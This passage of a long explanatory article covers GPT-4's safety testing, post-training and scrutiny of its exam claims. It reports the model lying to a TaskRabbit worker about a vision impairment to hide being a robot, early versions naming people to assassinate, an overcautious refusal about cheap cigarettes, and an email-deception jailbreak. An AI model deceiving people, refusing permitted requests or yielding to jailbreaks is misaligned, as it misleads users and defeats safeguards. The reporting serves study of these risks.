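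The test became famous for one episode. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. The episode is good evidence that the model could produce a purposeful lie, but little evidence of whether it could have run the larger operation.

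ARC tested only earlier versions of GPT-4, which it could not fine-tune, so its negative result does not strictly apply to the released model. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI said both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for further tests, though it wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, with ARC's own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

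### What post-training changed

OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 but kept changing the model until March. Labenz describes the first version he used as "purely helpful", meaning that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them, with reasons for each. Late in the project OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version still answered when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible.

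An early GPT-4 also refused requests it should have answered. In one of OpenAI's examples, it would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI traced such errors partly to ordinary RLHF. If the instructions given to human trainers are unclear about how to handle a certain kind of request, the reward model learns the wrong preference or none.

OpenAI's remedy was the rule-based reward model, which despite its name is a copy of GPT-4 with written instructions. It works as follows:

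1. The model in training answers a prompt.
2. The second copy of GPT-4 receives the answer, usually the prompt as well, and a rubric written by people.
3. Following the rubric, it sorts the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer that does not refuse.
4. The category determines an extra reward, which the training procedure adds to the reward from human preferences. On harmful prompts a good refusal earns it, and on prompts known to be safe an actual answer does.

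The size of the extra reward matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ordinary reward model gives 0.6 to a detailed answer about making a bomb and 0.4 to a polite refusal, because trainers usually prefer detailed answers. The rule-based model then adds w for a proper refusal and subtracts w for disallowed content. The refusal now scores 0.4 + w and the bomb answer 0.6 − w, so training favours the refusal only if w is greater than 0.1. If w is very large, it outweighs the human preferences, and the model learns little about which refusals are helpful. OpenAI said it calculated the best weights but did not publish them.

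The method lets a developer correct behaviour by rewriting a rubric, without collecting thousands of new human rankings. It also used GPT-4 to grade GPT-4's answers, so a harmful answer that the grader failed to recognise could go uncorrected.

OpenAI reported these results for the finished model:

| Measure | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for disallowed content | 82% less often |
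| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, according to policy | 29% more often |
| Toxic output on a standard set of prompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points higher |
| Avoiding invented details when working from a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher |

The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9. The 19 points are the difference in average accuracy between GPT-4 and the latest GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on internal tests that OpenAI had designed to provoke errors.

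These figures all compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so none of them measures how much GPT-4 itself improved between August and March. Some of the gain in factual accuracy could come from pretraining. TruthfulQA is more informative, because most of GPT-4's gain on it came only after post-training. OpenAI's examples comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch suggest that post-training also improved refusals, though OpenAI picked those examples by hand.

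The base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Post-training made the model's calibration much worse on the multiple-choice questions OpenAI used to check it.

The safety training was far from complete at launch. OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, could still produce forbidden content. In 2022 Labenz had written a prompt that told the model to trick a named target by email and threatened the model with jail if the target caught on. He reported that the prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023.

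### ChatGPT and the new Bing

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had been testing GPT-4 for more than three months, but ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5. Labenz was relieved, because it looked as if OpenAI was trying out its safety training on a weaker model first. Users broke ChatGPT's restrictions on the first day, but Labenz thought the restrictions worked much better than anything he had seen on the red team. Launching with the older model also fits iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models so that society can adjust gradually.

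The launch also supplied data for GPT-4's post-training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to make fewer false statements partly with data from ChatGPT, including answers flagged as untrue. To make GPT-4 harder to jailbreak, it also drew on records of how people had used earlier models. No group of 50 testers could have produced that many examples, so GPT-4 would probably have been a worse product if OpenAI had released it in the autumn.

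The new Bing reached the public in early February 2023, running on a model Microsoft called Prometheus. The Verge reported that month that Microsoft had tested it in the laboratory for several months and had planned to announce the product in late February, but the design leaked and Microsoft announced it within days. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft confirmed in the week of GPT-4's launch that people in the Bing preview had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

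During those five weeks, Bing's chatbot insisted on false statements and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Tom Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's team had urged Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing. The public therefore first used GPT-4 through a chatbot that was often less reliable than the one OpenAI released in March, and nobody outside the two companies could be sure that it was GPT-4.

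### The earlier test in India

Some people in India may have used GPT-4 before ChatGPT was released. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which found the post in February 2023, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those Bing users were getting at the time. A Microsoft spokesperson said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020.

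Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, gave a different account in a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test used the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran it without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models before release. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. A Microsoft spokesperson denied this and said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models.

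Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) contradicts that denial, reporting that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article covers a New Yorker investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test. In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model had posed a great risk, but wanted the companies to get used to following their own procedures.

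OpenAI's board apparently learned of the episode by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account of an employee taking a board member aside after a meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. The magazine refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", so it is unclear from this account which model was involved.

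Microsoft therefore very likely tested some form of GPT-4 in India in 2022. It is unclear when the test began and how many people took part. It is also uncertain whether the complaint of 23 November concerned GPT-4, since Microsoft could have run older models under the same codename. If the complaint did concern GPT-4, members of the public were talking to the model a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

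Microsoft says it and OpenAI set up the board's review process in 2021 and used the process for GPT-4. This is compatible with Campbell's testimony if the review came after the Indian test and before February 2023.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI has given the length of its safety work on GPT-4 as both six months and eight. In its launch announcement, it said it had spent six months aligning the model, and the copy of the system card on its website gives six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". OpenAI says it had been preparing the release since early August, a little over seven months before the launch on 14 March. Six months before launch was mid-September, by which time the first outside testers had presumably reported. Eight months before launch was mid-July, when the model was still being trained, but a start then is possible because OpenAI says it began some of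 the work earlier by testing checkpoints. Counting every calendar month from August to March also gives eight. The two figures therefore describe roughly the same period, during which OpenAI was still working on the model.

The gap between GPT-4's training and release was still long by later standards. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days.

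OpenAI said it waited partly because it feared that releasing GPT-4 would set off a race in which companies lowered their safety standards and built powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk". To estimate the effect, it recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. They predicted how different release dates, publicity and ways of selling the model would change measurable signs of a race. OpenAI credited four people for this work, including Kokotajlo.

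The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI delayed GPT-4 by another six months and publicised it more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 instead of waiting until about September. It wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a product offers new abilities that anyone can easily use. It named no product, but ChatGPT fits the description well. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to affect international stability mainly by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

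On one reading, OpenAI had a finished product by August and held it back for safety. GPT-4 already had most of the abilities that later made it famous. It could do well on exams, since post-training hardly changed those results, and at least one customer already found it transformative. The concern about a race also suggests that OpenAI would have had reasons to wait even if the model had behaved perfectly.

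The other reading is that GPT-4 was not yet fit to release, and the evidence for this is stronger. A company cannot offer millions of users a chatbot that names people to assassinate, and the first attempt at a safer version failed. After ARC had tested the model, OpenAI was still improving its ability to solve problems and handle longer texts. OpenAI's staff ran their adversarial tests on the launch version only four days before the release. The two readings overlap for a consumer chatbot, because much of what OpenAI counted as safety work, such as reducing false statements and pointless refusals, also improved the product.

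The case that OpenAI deliberately held GPT-4 back is strongest for the last five weeks, when Microsoft was already offering the model to the public and OpenAI was not. Even then, Bing's behaviour suggests that the model, or at least Microsoft's version of it, needed more work. OpenAI has not published the conditions GPT-4 had to meet for release or when it met them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was deliberate.

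## The exam and coding gains announced in March 2023 and later checks on them

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a table comparing the model's results with GPT-3.5's on 34 exams and contests designed for people. GPT-4 did better on 26, equally well on seven and worse on one. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for these exams.

### How OpenAI ran and scored the exams

OpenAI took its questions from recent official exams or from practice exams in study books for 2022 and 2023. For most multiple-choice sections, it collected two exams, used one to try out prompts and settings, then ran the other once and reported that score. Without this split, a developer could keep changing the prompt until the model happened to do well.

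Each multiple-choice prompt began with several solved questions from a similar exam, with explanations. The model then wrote an explanation for the new question and picked a letter. On written questions, it got a simple instruction and one attempt. OpenAI had the essays that tested writing graded by outside contractors who had marked such essays before. For other written answers, OpenAI's graders followed the official guidelines and looked only at technical content. OpenAI then combined the section scores using the best public approximation of each exam's scoring formula and worked out where the total would rank among human test takers.

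The GPT-3.5 model in the exam table was a standard version of ChatGPT, which could not see images. When a multiple-choice question included a picture, OpenAI gave text-only models only a meaningless file name. It also published scores for GPT-4 without images, which allow a fairer comparison. On the quantitative section of the GRE, GPT-3.5 got 147 out of 170, GPT-4 without images 157 and GPT-4 with images 163, so 6 of the 16 points gained came from seeing the diagrams. On most exams, images changed the score little or not at all.

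OpenAI mostly tested versions of GPT-4 from the last three weeks before the launch. For the biology olympiad it used a version from 16 December 2022, so about two weeks after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had a model that scored in the top 1% on that exam.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 / 400 | 298 / 400 | about 10th | about 90th |
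| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 / 150 | 87 / 150 | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 | 163 | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE Verbal | 154 / 170 | 169 / 170 | about 63rd | about 99th |
| SAT Math | 590 / 800 | 700 / 800 | about 70th | about 89th |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 / 150 | 30 / 150 | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
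| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Language | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 14th–44th | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |

Some of the percentiles are ranges because many students share the same grade.

GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in three of the seven exams where GPT-4 gained nothing: AP Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology. The two English papers and GRE Writing still left plenty of room to improve. But GPT-3.5 already wrote fluent prose, and GPT-4's better knowledge and reasoning may have counted for less in the marking of an essay on a novel. The drop on the AMC 10 was a single question out of 25 and could easily be chance.

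On multiple-choice questions from 28 exam sections, the base and post-trained models had nearly the same average score, 73.7% and 74.0%. Scores on individual sections changed a lot after post-training. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The microeconomics section had only 30 questions, so the fall was a difference of four answers. A small difference between two models on one exam is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in calculus or biology is far too large to dismiss on these grounds.

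### Academic benchmarks

OpenAI also tested the base model on standard academic benchmarks. The last column below shows the best earlier result from any system outside OpenAI's own evaluation, including systems tuned for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events) | 85.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
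| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% | 87.3% |

When scores are close to 100%, it helps to compare the number of mistakes. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 got 30.0% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 13.6%, less than half as many. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, GPT-4 made a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-3.5, although its score rose by 11 points. WinoGrande shows the smallest improvement in both score and mistakes, with about a third fewer mistakes.

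The gain of almost 35 points on GSM-8K is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI had mixed part of the benchmark's training set into GPT-4's pretraining data, so GPT-4 had trained on some problems of the same kind as the test problems. OpenAI advised reading the score as somewhere between that of a model with no training for the benchmark and that of a model tuned for it. It also labeled GPT-4's prompt as asking for step-by-step reasoning but gave no such label for GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out its working, some of the gap comes from the difference in prompts.

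GPT-4 also did well on MMLU in other languages. OpenAI translated the questions by machine into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 scored higher than any earlier model had in English. The translations sometimes lost information, which would have made the questions harder.

### How percentiles enlarge a gain

A percentile shows what share of other test-takers scored lower, so it depends on how close together their scores are. Freedman and Nappier (2023), in *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5*, gave both models the exam that American trainee plastic surgeons take every year. On the 2021 exam, GPT-3.5 got 51% of the questions right, which put it in the 3rd percentile of the 1,255 trainees, while GPT-4 got 78%, which put it in the 97th. On the 2022 exam, GPT-3.5 got 54% (8th percentile) and GPT-4 got 75% (88th percentile).

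If the trainees' scores follow a bell curve, the 3rd percentile lies 1.88 standard deviations below the average and the 97th lies 1.88 above it. The 27 points between the two models therefore cover 3.76 standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 7 points and the average about 64.5%. Roughly two-thirds of the trainees scored between 57% and 72%, so a 27-point gain was enough to pass almost all of them. If the standard deviation had been 20 points, the same gain would have been a rise from the 25th percentile to the 75th.

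The effect is strongest in the middle of the curve. On this exam, 7 more points would lift an average trainee from the 50th percentile to about the 84th, but would lift someone at the 97th by less than three percentile points. GPT-3.5 often scored below most people and GPT-4 above most of them, which is the kind of gain that looks largest in percentiles.

A small error in a score can also become a large error in percentile rank. Freedman and Nappier had limited access to GPT-4, so they gave it only the questions that GPT-3.5 had missed and counted the rest as correct. When they checked 25 of those assumed correct answers from the 2022 exam, GPT-4 got 22 right. If it missed the same share (12%) of all the questions they had counted as correct, its score on that exam would be about 69% instead of 75%. On the bell-curve assumption, its rank would fall from the 88th percentile to roughly the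 65th. A check of 25 questions is too small to settle the true figure, but GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by a wide margin either way.

### The bar exam claim

Katz and Bommarito, not OpenAI, ran the bar exam test with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal technology company. According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Casetext had recently launched a legal assistant, CoCounsel, and confirmed when GPT-4 came out that CoCounsel ran on it. Some of the testers therefore had a commercial interest in a good result. The team published the model's written answers and the marks they gave so that others could check them.

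The exam has 200 multiple-choice questions worth 200 points, six essays worth 120 and two practical tasks worth 80, in which candidates draft legal documents from supplied material. Katz and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions from a practice exam and the written questions from the July 2022 exam. They gave the model each written question one part at a time and lightly reworded the essay questions. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, then agreed on a mark for each answer.

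| Part of the exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 116 points | 157 points |
| Essays | 60 points (3.0 out of 6) | 84 points (4.2 out of 6) |
| Practical tasks | 37 points (2.8 out of 6) | 56 points (4.2 out of 6) |
| Total | 213 points | 297 points |

OpenAI gives the total as 298. The written answers differed more in substance than in length. On a question about expert witnesses, GPT-4 covered all four conditions in the relevant rule of evidence, while ChatGPT left one out and discussed another rule the question had not asked about. GPT-4 also made serious mistakes, for example in dividing the assets of an invalid trust.

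#### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned in a footnote "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts available online came from Illinois, which used a similar exam until 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart, but GPT-4's score is only at about the 68th on the July 2018 chart.

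The two charts differ because most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 in February 2019, compared with about 282 in July. The February ranking therefore compared GPT-4 mostly with people who had already failed the exam.

Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against four groups:

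| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For first-time candidates Martínez had to reconstruct the distribution. The average multiple-choice score among them is 143.8, and examiners scale the written part to match, so the average total is about 287.6. Martínez assumed a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

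σ = (x − μ) ÷ z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations from the average that corresponds to the share of candidates who failed. This gives a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including the 31 below the pass mark, so it outscored about 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its tables list that figure for a score of 300.

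Each of these groups is a reasonable choice for some purpose. The July figure is the natural correction to "the top 10% of test takers", because most people first sit the exam in July. The last row shows how GPT-4 compared with new lawyers, and its writing did badly against theirs.

These corrections lower GPT-4's percentile more than they reduce its gain over GPT-3.5, because Martínez also placed GPT-3.5 lower than OpenAI had, at about the 1st percentile of July candidates instead of the 10th. The gain falls from 80 percentile points to 67, and Martínez still called it impressive.

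#### Whether the score itself was right

Martínez reran the multiple-choice part 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported. Its score rose from 70.9% when the prompt only asked it to answer the question to 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among July candidates, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles.

The marks for the written part are less certain, and Martínez objected to how they were given. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question, while Katz and colleagues compared the answers with good answers by real candidates, for which no exact marks had been published. The two markers also reported no training in bar exam grading. Finally, official graders first mark a shared set of 30 anonymous essays to make sure that they agree with one another, whereas the two markers knew which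 model had written each answer. Katz and colleagues did show samples to other lawyers without naming the model, and those lawyers gave the same or higher marks.

The conversion from marks to points adds another uncertainty. GPT-4's 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and it received exactly 70% of the available points for both kinds of written task. In the real exam, examiners rescale written marks to match the spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the points a 4.2 earns depend on how well everyone else wrote.

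Even modest errors in scoring the writing would matter for the percentile. Martínez estimated that nine fewer points would lower GPT-4's writing score from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates. GPT-4 would still pass, because its total is 28 points above the usual pass mark. It would have to lose more than a fifth of its 140 writing points to fail.

Martínez also thought it odd that GPT-4 had improved so much on the bar essays and not at all on GRE Writing or AP English. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but the exams test different skills. Graders give marks on a bar essay for finding the right rule and applying it to the facts, and the multiple-choice results separately show that GPT-4 knew much more law than GPT-3.5.

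Martínez first circulated the critique in May 2023. Katz and colleagues published the final version of their study eleven months later and kept the total at 297. They acknowledged that they could not reproduce official marking, said they had tried to mark conservatively and invited readers to judge the answers. Martínez's percentiles do not contradict their conclusion that GPT-4 had passed in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. Later researchers have cited the corrected figures. For instance, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, give the 68th and 45th percentiles alongside the original claim.

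### Coding

GPT-4's gains in programming were much less even, and they depended heavily on the difficulty of the problems.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 / 41 | 31 / 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 / 80 | 21 / 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 / 45 | 3 / 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th percentile) | 392 (below 5th percentile) |

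LeetCode is a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-3.5 solved fewer than a third of its easy problems, while GPT-4 solved three-quarters, enough to make it a fairly useful assistant rather than an unreliable one. GPT-4 also solved about 2.6 times as many medium problems as GPT-3.5, but still failed on nearly three-quarters of them. On hard problems, there was very little difference between the two models.

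Codeforces hosts programming contests and rates participants with a version of chess's Elo system. OpenAI entered each model in simulations of ten recent contests, each with about six problems, and allowed ten attempts per problem. It then calculated the rating the model would settle at if it kept performing at that level. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero and pulled the averages down. On its best single contest, GPT-3.5 reached about 1000 and GPT-4 about 1300. Both models' averages were still below the ratings of at least 95% of human participants, so the percentile doesn't show GPT-4's real gain here, whereas it makes the gain on the surgery exam look larger.

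GPT-4's 19-point gain on HumanEval, which OpenAI had used for its advance predictions, looks smaller next to an older result. OpenAI's own table of scores lists 65.8% for GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method that outside researchers published in July 2022. CodeT has the model write many candidate programs and a set of tests for each problem. It then runs the programs on the tests and picks one from a group of programs that behave alike and pass many of the tests.

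Such a method works because a model often solves a problem on some attempts but not others. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time. It is difficult to tell which attempt succeeded, and the generated tests help with that.

Before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, researchers could get almost the same HumanEval score out of GPT-3.5. The step therefore looks smaller when GPT-4 is compared with the best technology available in 2022. This makes little difference for an ordinary user, because ChatGPT gave one answer to each request and did not run tests on it. The comparison also favours GPT-3.5, which needed many attempts to come close to what GPT-4 did in one. Developers could use the same method with GPT-4.

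### Contamination

Contamination could have inflated any of these scores. A model that saw a question during training, perhaps with a discussion of the answer, may remember the answer without being able to solve similar problems. GPT-4 trained on more text than anyone could inspect by hand, so OpenAI looked for overlaps automatically:

1. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the pretraining data.
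2. It took three random strings of 50 characters from each question.
3. If any of the three appeared in the pretraining data, it counted the question as contaminated.
4. It recalculated the score without those questions and reported the lower of the two results.

OpenAI found that none of the bar exam questions were contaminated, compared with 3% of those in the biology olympiad and 39% of those in the LSAT. GPT-4 correctly answered 64% of the contaminated LSAT questions and 84% of the clean ones, so removing the contaminated questions would have raised its score from 163 to 169. Differences on other exams were usually small and went in both directions. On HumanEval, 25% of the problems were contaminated, and excluding them lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.6%.

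The exams that overlapped most with GPT-4's training data were GRE Writing at 100%, AP English Literature at 92% and AP English Language at 79%. GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on any of them, though it had room to improve. On AP World History, where the overlap was 47%, both models got 4 out of 5. Seeing the questions in advance evidently did not help GPT-4 much on these exams. Contamination is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overall gains, although knowing an essay question is less useful than knowing the answer to a multiple-choice one.

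The method has a serious weakness, which OpenAI acknowledged. If a web page paraphrases a question or changes a few names, the strings no longer match. OpenAI also searched only for the questions, not the answers, and did not check the post-training data for exam questions.

Programming problems are especially exposed to this, because people discuss them and post solutions online. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. This split is very unlikely to be chance. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but memorization more plausibly explains most of the difference. OpenAI used recent contests for its own Codeforces test, which helps explain why GPT-4's rating was so low. That rating is therefore a better guide to how GPT-4 handles new problems than its results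 on old ones.

In medicine, comparing old and new questions gave a different result. The 2022 plastic surgery exam took place after September 2021, when most of the training data for both models ends. Freedman and Nappier found that GPT-4 scored 78% on the 2021 exam and 75% on the 2022 exam, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the 2022 exam. GPT-4's lead was 27 points in 2021 and 21 in 2022, so most of the gain remained on questions that GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen. Freedman and Nappier also gave GPT-3.5 the first half of each question and compared its continuation with the real second half. None of the 500 continuations was a close match, so there was no sign that GPT-3.5 had memorised the exams. They could not run this test on GPT-4.

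Public demonstrations deserve the same caution as exam scores. At the launch, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman showed GPT-4 calculating a couple's taxes from sections of the American tax code. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) reports that the calculation later turned out to be wrong and that the example came from an academic dataset.

Contamination probably inflated estimates of GPT-4's programming ability more than it inflated the exam results. GPT-4 made gains on the bar exam, the surgery exams and the recent programming contests, and in each case either OpenAI or outside testers found little or no sign of contamination.

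### Blind comparisons and independent exams

Exam scores are weak evidence of whether people get better answers to their own questions. To measure this, OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's paid service for developers. For each prompt, it showed human judges one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, unlabeled and in random order. The judges preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

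GPT-4 clearly did better, with a success rate of 70.2%, but GPT-3.5 did at least as well on about three prompts in ten. That rate corresponds to a lead of about 150 Elo points, roughly the gap between a good club chess player and a slightly weaker one. This improvement looks more modest than a rise from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of bar exam takers.

The prompts probably made the difference look smaller than it was. People had written them for the older models, so they mostly asked for things those models could already do, and two good answers to an easy request may differ only in style. OpenAI removed prompts with sensitive content. It also removed very short and very common prompts, which should have made the sample a little harder. The judges had to decide which answer the user would have wanted, and they may have missed subtle factual errors, which GPT-4 made less often.

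Some of the most convincing evidence came from university teachers who marked GPT-4 on their own exams. The economist Bryan Caplan recalls in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics exam. He was so unimpressed that he made a public bet with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI. Under the terms in his *AI Bet*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five.

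About three months later, a reader ran the same exam through GPT-4. Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A and enough for fourth place in the class. He had expected perhaps a C that year, a B within three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. He did not concede, because he still thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Matthew Barnett marked a separate attempt in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, though not by a large margin.

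Caplan knew he was marking an AI and had bet money on its failure, so he is unlikely to have been generous. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about the arguments of particular economists, whose work it could have read in training, but only 3 out of 10 when it had to work out what happens to mechanics' wages if a government starts to license them. Licensing reduces the supply of mechanics, which pushes wages up, but GPT-4 answered that wages might not rise.

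Caplan had published the exam with model answers on his blog in January 2023, and he first thought GPT-4 had seen them. Friends assured him that it had no new training data. To check, he repeated the test in April with his latest exam, from a different course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that GPT-4 got 74 points out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. Neither luck nor leaked answers explains both results well.

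ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's exam and GPT-4 an A, but GPT-4 did worse on other teachers' exams. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who was working at OpenAI at the time, gave it a B on the final exam of his undergraduate course in April 2023. The same month, the economist Steven Landsburg tested it on questions from recent final exams in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, he reported that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 90 and ChatGPT had scored 0.

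## The public and policy reaction in 2023

GPT-4 came out while people were still reacting to ChatGPT, and later accounts often mix up the effects of the two. Drafting dates help separate them. A text that officials drafted before GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 was not a response to its exam results, and one drafted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was not a response to either.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Main cause |
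|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Lead negotiators in the European Parliament propose rules for general-purpose AI | Under way since 2021, more urgent after ChatGPT |
| 29 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter | GPT-4, on top of older concerns |
| 30 March | Italy's data protection authority acts against ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| 24 April | Britain funds a taskforce on large AI models | Under way before GPT-4 |
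| 4 May | US Vice President Kamala Harris meets AI executives | Mostly ChatGPT |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies in the US Senate | Mostly ChatGPT |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk | Both models, and older concerns |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI | Both models, and earlier policy work |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | Both models |
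| 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Under way since 2021, expanded after ChatGPT |

### Launch coverage and polls

Much of the launch coverage repeated OpenAI's exam results, especially the bar exam. Journalists also covered GPT-4 as a continuation of the ChatGPT story. The day after the release, *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) treated GPT-4, ChatGPT and the coming rivals from Google and Meta as a single problem for lawmakers.

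Few people could try GPT-4. OpenAI offered it to ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 a month, while the free version stayed on GPT-3.5. Microsoft's Bing was the main free way to use GPT-4. In a Pew Research Center survey from 13 to 19 March, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had tried it.

Pew also asked Americans whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. OpenAI trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between the first two surveys, but opinion shifted only after people had heard about the models. The surveys are too far apart to separate the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4, though ChatGPT is the more likely cause because it was the product most people knew.

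### The pause letter

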